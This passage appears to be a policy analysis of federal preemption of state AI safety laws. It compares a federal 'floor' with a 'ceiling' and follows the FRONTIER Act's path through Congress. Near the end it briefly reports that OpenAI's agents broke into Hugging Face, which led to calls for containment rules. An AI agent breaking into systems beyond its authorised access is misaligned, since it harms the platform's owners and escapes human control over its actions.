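Fiefia's Utah proposal is harder to classify. Its requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents could fall within the banned areas if they concern catastrophic risks, but its whistleblower protections probably would not. At the December panel, Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That provision matches the June draft. The July summary gives no end date, so its preemption could last longer, though it would cover fewer laws.

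### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

A federal floor sets minimum protections and lets states require more, while a ceiling prevents states from setting stricter rules. Suppose federal law gave developers 10 days to report a serious incident, while one state gave them three days and another gave them 30. With a ceiling, the deadline would be 10 days everywhere. With a floor, it would be three days in the first state and 10 in the second.

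The FRONTIER Act as introduced works much like a ceiling on state law in the three areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would make it a floor, preempting state laws less protective than the bill and leaving more protective ones in force.

This would give the attorneys general most of what they want, because a state could still respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, supports a similar approach in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption deal with direct contradictions.

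Companies would get less uniformity. A developer that wanted one procedure nationwide would have to follow the strictest state on each point, and California could in practice set the standard for everyone. But a strong federal floor might reduce the number of separate state laws by giving states less reason to pass them. Schruers said at the panel that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal and that the question was whether the country had a harmonized approach.

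A floor also requires someone to decide which law is more protective. That is easy when one law requires reports within three days and the other within 10. But one state might demand faster reports about fewer kinds of incidents, or replace an annual audit with a right for employees to alert regulators. If the final text does not say how to compare such laws, developers and states will probably have to settle the question in court.

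Congress could vary its approach by subject. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI framework includes the Kids Online Safety Act, whose preemption provision would let states go further to protect children, according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that by early September the House had only referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees. One sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for a committee to consider amendments that month. He wanted to add rules on containing AI models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

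House committees had approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As of 29 November, Trahan had not released the full text of the revised FRONTIER Act, so the exact wording of the federal floor was still unknown. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed expires then. Supporters would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in the next Congress, when Democrats will control the House.
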